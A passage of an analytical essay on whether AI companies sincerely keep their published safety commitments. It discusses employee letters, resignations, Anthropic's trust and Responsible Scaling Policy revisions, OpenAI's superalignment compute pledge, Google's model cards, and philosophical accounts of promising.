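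The letter is fairly good evidence of what individuals believe. It shows that concern about AI extends well beyond safety teams to the people who direct research. Signing is easy, especially at a company whose chief executive has also signed, but it is hard to see why so many people would sign if they thought the danger was invented.

Senior people at all four companies signed the statement, but only OpenAI and Anthropic took a position on it. According to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI posted that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic posted that its own research pointed to the need for tools to do so. Meta declined to comment, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Google said it was committed to developing AI safely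 and securely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The signatories included a vice-president for AI safety at Google and Meta's director of alignment and risk.

This shows that an outsider cannot work out a company's position by counting signatures. Google and Meta did not necessarily oppose the letter, since a company can have many reasons to say nothing. According to a note on the letter's website, the signatories' comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views.

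OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, so we can ask whether the endorsements were sincere. The letter says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks a government to help. The endorsements did not express an intention to slow down, so a company that went on racing could still have meant its endorsement. It would be harder to believe a company that endorsed the letter and then lobbied against the tools the letter asked for, or assigned nobody to work on them. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved. OpenAI told Gold that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government. Staff time and money spent on that work would be better evidence of OpenAI's dispositions than the post was.

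### A researcher resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that neither it nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he believed what he wrote. In a talk at Stanford that autumn, he admitted to keeping his OpenAI shares because he likes money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People can hold a belief sincerely without giving up everything for it, though keeping the shares made him an awkward spokesman.

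We can learn much less about Anthropic from his resignation. Coxon had worked there for four months, and told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His worry is about how the company is disposed to act, which is the right thing to consider when judging its sincerity. But his prediction is only modest evidence of that disposition, because he was one employee and worked on training new models, not on safety procedures.

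In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. If he is right, the staff's conviction is part of the reason for Anthropic's speed, and more worried staff would not necessarily make the company more cautious.

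Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the risk, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, so we can't predict what the company will do from the belief they share. Hubinger's remark that the company is trying is relevant to its sincerity, and he is well placed to judge, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. To check it, an outsider would need to know what happens when safety and speed conflict. Anthropic had recently announced steps to put safety first in such cases, according to Associated Press. The important questions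 are who at the company decides that there is a conflict, and whether that person can stop a training run.

Coxon's earlier career shows how little effect a private belief can have on its own. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says he worried about superintelligence while at OpenAI but assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. A friend tried to talk him out of working on the early stage of training, which the friend thought might be dangerous for the world, but he carried on. Until he resigned, his fears seem to have made little difference to what OpenAI or Anthropic built.

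Resigning made Coxon's warning public, but people who leave can no longer object from inside, so resignations make convinced staff less able to protect a company's safety rules. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, and his departure probably mattered more to the company's safety work than Coxon's. By the time of the Stanford talk, Coxon was unsure whether he would have had more effect by staying and doing safety research.

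### Founders and trustees

A founder's beliefs become the company's stance when its budgets, appointments and release rules depend on them, and would still do so under a successor who thought differently. People can mistake one for the other, particularly when the founder signs open letters. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Amodei's view would be Anthropic's stance only if the company's decisions followed from it. If a founder can settle every question alone, the stance is still his own, and it lasts only until he leaves or changes his mind.

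Anthropic's plan for selling shares to the public, set out in filings in the autumn of 2026, relies partly on its founders and partly on rules. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the seven co-founders will decide by majority vote how to use a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on key corporate matters. In the filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", an appeal to their character that investors and the public have to take largely on trust. But because the founders must vote, none of them can turn a private conviction into the company's decision alone.

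The Long-Term Benefit Trust depends more on rules. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

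Suppose Anthropic's founders have retired, and a new chief executive wants to abolish the tests that delay releases. If the staff are indifferent, nobody inside will object for the public's sake. But the trustees could still replace the directors who allowed it, and the new chief executive would know this. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under the filings, once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. Even if the trust's shares passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit purpose.

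These arrangements help with fragility, but they don't make the company care about the public if it doesn't already. The public benefit purpose requires the board to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the mission, but it doesn't require the board to keep any particular test. The trustees can act only on what they find out, and a quiet cut in the safety team's budget might never reach them. Indifference also becomes a serious problem at their level. An alienated tester works well because somebody checks her work, but nobody above the trustees checks theirs in the same way, so a trustee who had joined for the prestige could let the chief executive do as he liked.

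OpenAI has a comparable body. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can replace them. The company's history shows how much such a power depends on the staff. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the legal authority to do, but he returned within days, after most employees threatened to leave. A safety body that overruled a popular chief executive would face the same difficulty, unless enough staff cared about its reasons.

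### Could it all be a matter of individuals?

An individualist can accept nearly everything so far and still insist that only people can be sincere. On this view, the Firm F that released the dangerous model on Thursday was simply worse organised than the Firm F that held it back. A bonus scheme can protect people without caring about them, just as a smoke alarm does. The individualist can also say that whoever had the authority to speak for Anthropic and OpenAI chose to endorse the July letter, while their counterparts at Meta and Google did not. This explains the endorsements well without assuming that companies have minds.

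Rozeboom reports a more precise version of the objection from David Rönnegard, who holds that a moral agent must be able to be aware of its own decision-making and of the intentions it forms, and that companies cannot be. Another objection comes from Donald Davidson's claim that nothing can have a single mental state without a whole background of others. If so, we cannot credit Firm F with concern for the public while leaving open whether it has a mind. Rozeboom replies to Rönnegard that moral credit requires only acting out of direct concern for others. He says he cannot deal with Davidson's claim in his paper and points to Bratman's approach, so that objection remains open.

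The smoke alarm is a useful comparison, but an alarm responds only to smoke and makes no pledges. Firm F told the public that it would look out for them, and people decided how far to rely on it. When the firm released the model on Thursday, they had reason to complain that it hadn't meant what it said. The individualist has to find a person who deserves that complaint. Sometimes there is one, such as an executive who approved the pledge despite knowing about the contracts. But if the executives who signed the contracts left before others wrote the pledge, and the writers reasonably assumed that the release rules matched it, everyone may have been sincere. The individualist then has to say that the complaint is mistaken and the pledge was merely false, even though the firm would have broken it in the same way with any other staff in the same posts.

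The bonus scheme is harder for an individualist to explain. The individualist might say that the concern for the public belongs to whoever designed the scheme, but the designers may have wanted cheaper insurance, and it cannot belong to the testers, who want the money. Yet even after everyone who set up the scheme has left, the firm goes on looking for dangers to the public, including ones the designers never thought of, and holds models back when it finds them. An individualist can describe this without the word "sincere", by saying that whoever holds these posts will protect the public because the rules reward them for it. But the firm's pledge could still be true or false under that description, and nobody could tell which by asking the staff what they believe.

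## Does following a published framework show that the company means it?

Outsiders can rarely watch a release committee at work or read a bonus scheme, but they can often check whether a company has followed its framework. If it has, that seems a reason to trust it, though how good a reason depends on what else could explain its compliance. Firm T followed every step of its framework and still released a model that could start a bank run.

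### Two ways for a policy to come loose

Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice decoupling. In a 1977 article, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them, whether or not the policies help with the work. A school keeps careful records of its teachers' certificates and its pupils' grades, but hardly anyone inspects the lessons. Enforcing every policy would interfere with teaching, and abolishing the policies would damage the school's reputation, so the school keeps them and the staff work much as before.

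Firm F would have a gap of this kind if its framework required outside testing before every release and it skipped the testing whenever a launch date was close. In a real case, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it was tested. xAI's framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The company published a card about six weeks after the launch.

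In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a different gap, in which staff can carry out a policy faithfully even though its steps have little to do with the end they were supposed to serve. They thought this was becoming more common as auditors, donors and rating agencies checked up on organisations. An organisation that expects an inspection has to put its policy into practice. But it is easier for an inspector to tell whether staff took a step than whether it did any good, so organisations spend money on steps that nobody has shown to work.

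### Full compliance in nineteen seconds

Suppose Firm F's framework requires a trained reviewer to read every conversation that a filter flags as possible work on a weapon. At first the filter flags 60 conversations a day, and six reviewers have time to think about each one. A year later the firm has many more users, and the filter flags 9,000 a day. Each of the six reviewers now has 1,500 to read in an eight-hour day, which leaves about nineteen seconds per conversation. They open every one and click "no concern" on nearly all of them. The firm truthfully reports full compliance, and an auditor who counted the reviews would agree.

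This does not yet make the firm insincere, since it may not have noticed the problem, or may be hiring as fast as it can. On the dispositional account, its sincerity depends on how it responds when a reviewer tells her manager that nobody can judge a conversation about chemistry in nineteen seconds. If the firm hires more reviewers, improves the filter or admits that the reviews no longer catch much, it is still guided by the purpose of the commitment. But the manager's only target may be the share of flags that his team closes by midnight, and he may have nobody to pass the complaint to. The firm could then meet the requirement for years without being disposed to stop anyone from building a weapon, and its pledge to protect the public would be insincere.

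A similar doubt arises about one of Anthropic's rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reports Dario Amodei's comments on the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Presumably such a rule is meant to make somebody weigh whether an attack is justified. But a human who had nineteen seconds to approve a target would satisfy its wording as well as one who had studied the target for a day, and a company that doesn't know how the military used its system can't tell which happened. A military customer may not let its supplier find out, and Anthropic had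 earlier lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use. Anthropic's ignorance would count against its sincerity mainly if it could have found out and preferred not to.

Compliance is still evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would be less likely to comply. Suppose an investor thinks Firm F is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and then learns that it has published its new model's scores on tests of ability. If every AI company would do that to attract customers, she has learned nothing about the firm's sincerity. She then learns that the firm pays a team to look for dangers that its framework does not list. If four in five sincere companies would do this, but only one in five insincere ones, the probability that Firm F is sincere rises from 50 to 80 per cent. So an outsider should give most weight to steps that a company would have little reason to take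 unless it cared about safety.

### Talk in place of action

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson gave a less innocent explanation of why organisations say one thing and do another. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), he argued that an organisation facing conflicting demands may satisfy some by what it says, some by what it decides and the rest by what it does. If investors want Firm F to release its model in March and politicians want it to slow down, the firm can release the model on schedule and announce a safety council in April. Nobody has to plan a deception, because the product department deals with the investors and the policy department deals with the politicians. Brunsson did not regard this simply as a vice, since it may be how an organisation survives such demands.

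He later added that saying one thing can make it easier to do the opposite. If the safety council calms the politicians, Firm F can release a model it would otherwise have had to delay, so the announcement would be a sign of less caution, not more.

The Future of Life Institute finds that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. The evidence about legislation needs some care, because a company can want regulation and, without contradicting itself, oppose a particular bill it thinks is bad. It would be harder to defend a company that opposed every bill requiring what its own framework already promised.

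### Talk that runs ahead of practice

In *Talk-action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) take a more favourable view of the gap between words and deeds. They study "aspirational talk", in which managers describe what they want their organisation to become. In earlier work, they had argued that such talk can encourage improvement even when practice lags behind it, so a company that stayed silent until its practice was perfect might improve more slowly.

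Christensen and colleagues draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished the act of uttering words from their force and from their effect on listeners. When a company announces a recycling policy, the announcement immediately has the force of a serious undertaking. Its effect depends on how its audience responds, including staff, customers, critics and the company itself. This can take years, and Christensen and colleagues think that talk about difficult aims needs constant adjustment along the way. A mismatch between the company's words and its practice on the day of the announcement therefore proves little about whether the company means what it says.

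They deliberately leave out Searle's sincerity condition because, they write, a spokesperson's state of mind is difficult to establish and strictly irrelevant to whether the statement succeeds. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it leaves open whether the company is sincere. On the dispositional account, that never depended on the spokesperson's mind. The company's procedures determine whether its words can change what it does, and outsiders can sometimes find this out.

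Suppose Firm F announces that within two years outside reviewers will be able to stop any of its releases. It has no such reviewers yet. At the next budget meeting an engineer quotes the announcement, and the finance chief, who would rather not pay, agrees that the firm has to find the money. People inside the firm now treat the announcement as a reason to act, and the firm was sincere in making it if its procedures already gave public aims this kind of weight. If the finance chief instead replies that the announcement was only an ambition, while the communications department keeps using it to recruit staff, the announcement does nothing to bring the reviewers closer and may delay demands for them.

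The defence therefore works when people inside or outside the company can hold it to its words with some chance of success. Listeners must also be able to tell whether the company is stating an aim or reporting what it already does. If Firm F says "we test every model" when it tests half of them, its statement is false, however much it inspires the testers. The defence also weakens over time. If two years pass and the firm still has no reviewers, no budget and no explanation, it is hard to keep believing that it was working towards its aim.

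The pledges that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks provide a rough test of whether commitments change practice. Stelling and colleagues report that twelve companies had published one by the time of their study and six had not, including Mistral and Inflection AI. The pledge may well have led some of the twelve to publish, though not all of them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the summit. Practice can also weaken commitments. An early draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, had no such thresholds. The company may have had other reasons for removing them, but the order of events does not suggest that the draft was guiding its releases.

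### What a charge of washing has to show

People who accuse a company of "safety-washing" are borrowing from older complaints about greenwashing. In 2011, Magali Delmas and Vanessa Burbano defined greenwashing as performing poorly on the environment while communicating positively about that performance. By this definition, a company that pollutes and says nothing is not greenwashing, and neither is one that boasts about a good record. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell focused instead on companies that disclose the good news and leave out the bad. By their standard, a company that makes only true statements can still be washing, as Nicotella was with its e-cigarette.

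In a 2016 review of research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), Shawn Pope and Arild Wæraas argued that successful "CSR-washing" requires five conditions to be met at once, and that it is rarer than most critics suppose. They were asking whether washing works, but a company can be insincere even when it doesn't. If Firm F publishes a misleading framework that nobody believes, the firm gains nothing but is still insincere.

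A critic who accuses Firm F of safety-washing has to show that the firm led people to expect something, that its practice falls short, and that the shortfall is more than an honest mistake or a delay it has admitted. Many accusations fail on the last point. If Firm F promised yearly audits and missed one because its auditor went bankrupt, it broke its promise but was not safety-washing. The accusation is much stronger if the firm cancels the auditor's contract and keeps repeating the promise in its advertisements.

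Mistral shows why a poor safety record is not enough to prove a company insincere. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last in its review and says the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. People who think those risks are serious can fairly blame Mistral for that, but a company that plays down the risks is not pretending to worry about them. The better complaint is that Mistral signed the Seoul pledge and did not publish the framework it had promised. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its models are open for others to modify, so the businesses that use them can build in the safety controls they need.

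### What three studies measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of whether AI companies kept their word. It scored all sixteen signatories of the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. This study, the framework grading by Stelling and colleagues and the review by the Future of Life Institute all rank companies, but they measure different things.

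| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 16 companies | 12 frameworks | 9 companies |
| Evidence | Companies' own public documents, to December 2024 | The frameworks' text | Public documents, news reports, test scores and a survey, to June 2026 |
| Scoring | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37 indicators and seven reviewers, who gave letter grades |
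| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Average | Mean 53% | Median 18% | Median D- |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |
| Mainly scores | Disclosure | Wording | Disclosure, wording and some behaviour |

A low score for disclosure can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if its own documents showed that it had done what an indicator described. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average on that commitment is 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the results, because Palantir gets zero in the first and full marks in the second.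 Either way, most companies scored zero. But some of them may protect their weights well and see no reason to publish details that could help thieves.

High scores are not always evidence of sincerity either. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. All sixteen got the point for reporting what their models can do, which the researchers note the market rewards. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit such steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter rule. This makes the scoring consistent, but a score that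 leaves out the contradictory conduct is little evidence of how a company weighs children's safety against its other aims.

One indicator comes closer to measuring dispositions. A company earns a point if it gives its trust and safety team, which deals with misuse of its products, enough resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection got that point, and the evidence is still what the companies wrote about themselves. The study also cannot show whether a company did anything *because* of its pledge. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the second group 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean that some of them had promised to do what they were already doing.

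Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks commit companies to, using standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A sentence beginning "we will" earned more than one beginning "we may consider". The scores are good evidence of what companies led people to expect, which the expression condition of Rozeboom's account makes the starting point, but much weaker evidence of what guides their decisions. A company could copy the best-scoring passages from all twelve frameworks and score 54 per cent, three times the median, without changing anything it does. The ranking also depends on scoring only the wording. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind, while assessments that also count safety research and model cards put Google DeepMind well ahead.

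Their most telling result is that no company scored above 10 per cent for committing to a process for finding previously unidentified kinds of risk. Such a process was the difference between Firm F and Firm T, so all twelve companies look like Firm T on paper, though some may not be like it in practice. Anthropic described open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in 2022, but the researchers gave no credit for work outside the frameworks, since the company might have stopped doing it. Two other facts complicate the grades. SaferAI, the non-profit where the researchers did the work, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they graded.

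The Future of Life Institute used more kinds of evidence, including accidents, lawsuits and the treatment of whistleblowers, so its reviewers could notice policies that companies had but did not follow. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but the reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising it. The reviewers also asked who can stop a release. They recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a breach of a threshold to a decision about release. These findings concern the companies' dispositions, since they are about what would happen in a case that may not have come up yet.

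A different finding made the news. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a public-radio item, reported the reviewers' complaint that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts". All four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. This finding is about the wording of commitments, which a company might change in bad faith or because it had honestly changed its mind.

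The review's overall grades deserve less weight than its specific findings. The institute assumes that companies' official reports are true because it cannot verify them. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. The part on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so it does not independently confirm the earlier grading. As Axios notes, the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and its panel includes several people who share its fears. Readers therefore have reason to check the evidence behind a grade, though not to dismiss the grade.

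Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was affecting discussions inside the companies and that their taking part "shows that they care". The first claim, if true, would be a small example of what companies say influencing what they do. The second is too generous. Five of the nine companies answered, but filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, and a poor answer can do a company less harm than conspicuously failing to answer.

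### OpenAI's fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI systems much cleverer than people. The company announced that it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

Many people thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its computing power, but it had promised only a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If it had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 by the fourth year, the pledge would cover 20 units, or an average of five a year, which would be half of one per cent of its computing power in the fourth year. That was still a large amount for a research team. But if OpenAI knew how people had understood the pledge, it could have corrected them.

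Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Sam Altman replied, agreeing that the company had much more to do. *Fortune* then reported, citing several unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to the pledged 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. When American senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI answered that it had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this in public but did not say how much computing power that work had used.

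The original announcement partly supports this reply, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement dedicated the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. "Safety work across the company" could include filtering abusive messages out of ChatGPT, which is worth doing but is not what the 20 per cent was for. With a definition that wide, OpenAI might keep the pledge without doing much to solve the problem of control.

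The four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet say that OpenAI has failed to spend the amount it promised. Leike's complaint and *Fortune*'s report are better evidence of how the company made decisions in 2023 and 2024. If the team had to compete with product teams for chips, and usually lost, then the pledge had little effect on how OpenAI allocated them. *Fortune*'s sources may not have known what other teams were spending, and OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the totals and what it counted. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research and the highest score of all. But they used a yes-or-no indicator, which didn't measure whether the research had received the promised fifth.

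### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Until then, the public could use what Google described as its most intelligent model but could not read how the company had tested it for dangers. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would report publicly on the abilities, limits and risks of their most powerful new models.

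The company replied that an experimental release was a limited way of getting feedback. Tulsee Doshi, head of the Gemini product team, told *TechCrunch* that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. The first card came out in April and general availability followed in June, so Google published the card sooner than Doshi had said it would. Critics found the first card thin, and Google later added to it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google answered that it was honouring them, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

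Nothing in this shows that Google neglected the tests, and three weeks is not long. But a public report is useful because it lets outsiders spot dangers the company has missed, and they need it as soon as large numbers of people can use the model, whatever the company calls the release. If a product team can postpone the report by labelling a release "experimental", Google can follow its own rule and still publish too late to help.

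Google did better later, publishing the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it launched the model in November 2025. It may have changed its procedure because of the criticism, or because new European rules gave it another reason to have the card ready. We would learn more from knowing what Google would do if a model were ready to launch and its card were not.

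## Can a company sincerely make a pledge that competition may lead it to drop?

Suppose Firm F's board is about to publish its pledge to hold back any model above the danger threshold until its safeguards work. One director points out that two competitors are close behind, neither has made such a pledge, and investors will be furious if Firm F holds back a finished model while its competitors sell theirs. She thinks there is a fair chance that the board will give in to this pressure and release the model early. The other directors agree, and the board publishes the pledge anyway. On Searle's account, the pledge is sincere if the firm intends to hold the model back. But it is not obvious that the firm can intend this while believing there is a fair chance it won't.

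### The billionaire's toxin

In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can tell what you intend and will pay you in the morning, and you can keep the money even if you don't drink. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring someone to force you.

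You know that by the afternoon you will have nothing to gain from drinking the toxin, so you know you won't drink it, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka concluded that we can't form an intention just because it would be useful to have it, and that we need a reason to do the thing itself.

Firm F's position is similar if it gets most of the benefit of its pledge early. Say the pledge attracts $300 million from cautious investors, and holding back a model for six months would cost $200 million. By the time the model is finished, the firm already has the investors' money.

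Unlike the drinker, though, Firm F normally has a reason to do what it pledged, because the model is dangerous. If a competitor is about to take its customers, holding the model back costs more but still protects the public, and the firm can intend to bear that cost. But if a competitor has already released a model that can do the same harm and has no safeguards, anyone who wants to build a weapon can use that one, so Firm F protects hardly anybody by holding back its own. It can then intend to hold back only if it has some other reason, such as wanting people to believe its next pledge.

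David Gauthier argued in 1994 that it can be rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. By that test, Firm F should hold the model back, since it would still be $100 million better off than if it had never made the pledge. The usual reply is that the firm keeps the $300 million either way and should consider only what it can still change.

An organisation also has an option that Kavka ruled out for the drinker. It can give the decision to somebody who will have a reason to keep the pledge, such as a release manager who would lose her bonus if she released the model. If that arrangement would hold the model back, then on the dispositional account the firm intends to hold it back, even if the directors don't want to when the time comes. The arrangement must also be hard for the board to undo, because otherwise the directors could cancel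 it when they wanted to release the model.

### Promising against the evidence

*The Promising Puzzle* discusses promises to do things that many people try and fail to do, such as being faithful, being on time or quitting smoking. Someone who makes such a promise seems insincere if they expect to fail, but seems to be ignoring the evidence if they expect to succeed.

Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that a promise can be sincere and rational even when the evidence suggests you won't keep it. If keeping it is up to you, your reasons for keeping it help determine what you can rationally believe you will do. So you can sometimes rationally believe that you will keep it despite the evidence.

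Suppose ten companies have made a pledge like Firm F's, and six of them dropped it when a competitor caught up. A journalist should probably expect Firm F to drop its pledge too. But it would be odd for Firm F's board to conclude from the same figures that it was bound to give in, because the board itself decides whether to keep the pledge. The directors can consider the reasons for holding back a dangerous model, judge them good enough, and expect to act on them.

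This answer suits a person better than a company, because some of the directors who vote today may have left by the time the model is finished. They can't decide for their successors and have to predict how they will vote instead. Firm F can rely on Marušić's answer only as far as today's decision settles what happens later, for example through release rules that a future board would find hard to change.

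Perhaps the board should promise only to try. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) reply to Marušić that responsible people typically do this when they see a significant chance of failure. *Promising to Try* reports Marušić's objection that a promise to try either requires you to resist temptation, in which case you are still promising against the evidence, or doesn't, in which case you haven't committed yourself to enough. In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) adds that promising only to try is always wrong when an act is entirely up to you, because it disguises a choice as something beyond your control.

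A safety framework needs both promises to try and promises to do. Firm F can't be sure that it can build a safeguard that stops every attack, or that it can prevent a foreign government from stealing its model, so it should promise to try. But Firm F decides whether to release the model, so it should promise outright to hold back a dangerous one. If it wrote "we will try to hold back dangerous models", it would be treating its own future decision as something outside its control.

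### Four ways to drop a pledge

Suppose a competitor releases a powerful model on Tuesday and Firm F releases its own dangerous model on Friday, despite its pledge. This could happen in at least four ways.

- **A lying promise.** The board never intended to hold a model back.
- **Weak resolve.** The board did intend to, but its rules and its nerve gave way when the time came.
- **A conditional pledge.** The published text allowed a release if a competitor had already released something comparable.
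- **An honest change of mind.** The firm has learnt something which convinces it that holding the model back no longer serves the end of its commitment.

Each of these leads us to expect different things of the way the company drops its pledge.

| | Timing | Notice | Reasons | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying promise | When the pledge first costs anything | As little as possible | Whatever sounds best | Nothing, or vaguer words |
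| Weak resolve | When a finished model is waiting | Little, as the firm expected to hold out | Ones it would have rejected a month earlier | A promise to do better next time |
| Conditional pledge | When the stated condition is met | In the original text | That the condition is met | Whatever the original text provides |
| Honest change of mind | When the evidence changes, even if no release is near | Before the firm acts on it | Something it did not know when it pledged | Another means to the same end |

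Real cases can involve both honest and dishonest motives, and a clever liar can imitate an honest change of mind by revising the pledge a few months before it becomes hard to keep. A replacement pledge that will require the company to give something up is harder to fake than the reasons it gives for the change.

A condition counts only if it appears in the text, since readers can't allow for one that the directors kept to themselves.

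### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter safeguards for more capable models, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. The first version had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

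Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the commitment but gave the company more discretion over when it applied. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses under the first version, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. The company deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but it responded to the lateness partly by giving itself more time, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

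Version 2 also widened the exception. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The version took effect in May 2025 with one change, which removed the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into operation for the first time that same month. It argued that the danger came mainly from tricks that could get large numbers of users past the safeguards, and much less from theft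 by an employee. That may be right, but a company can't expect outsiders to take such an argument on trust when it weakens a requirement in the month it first has to meet it.

### What version 3.0 promises

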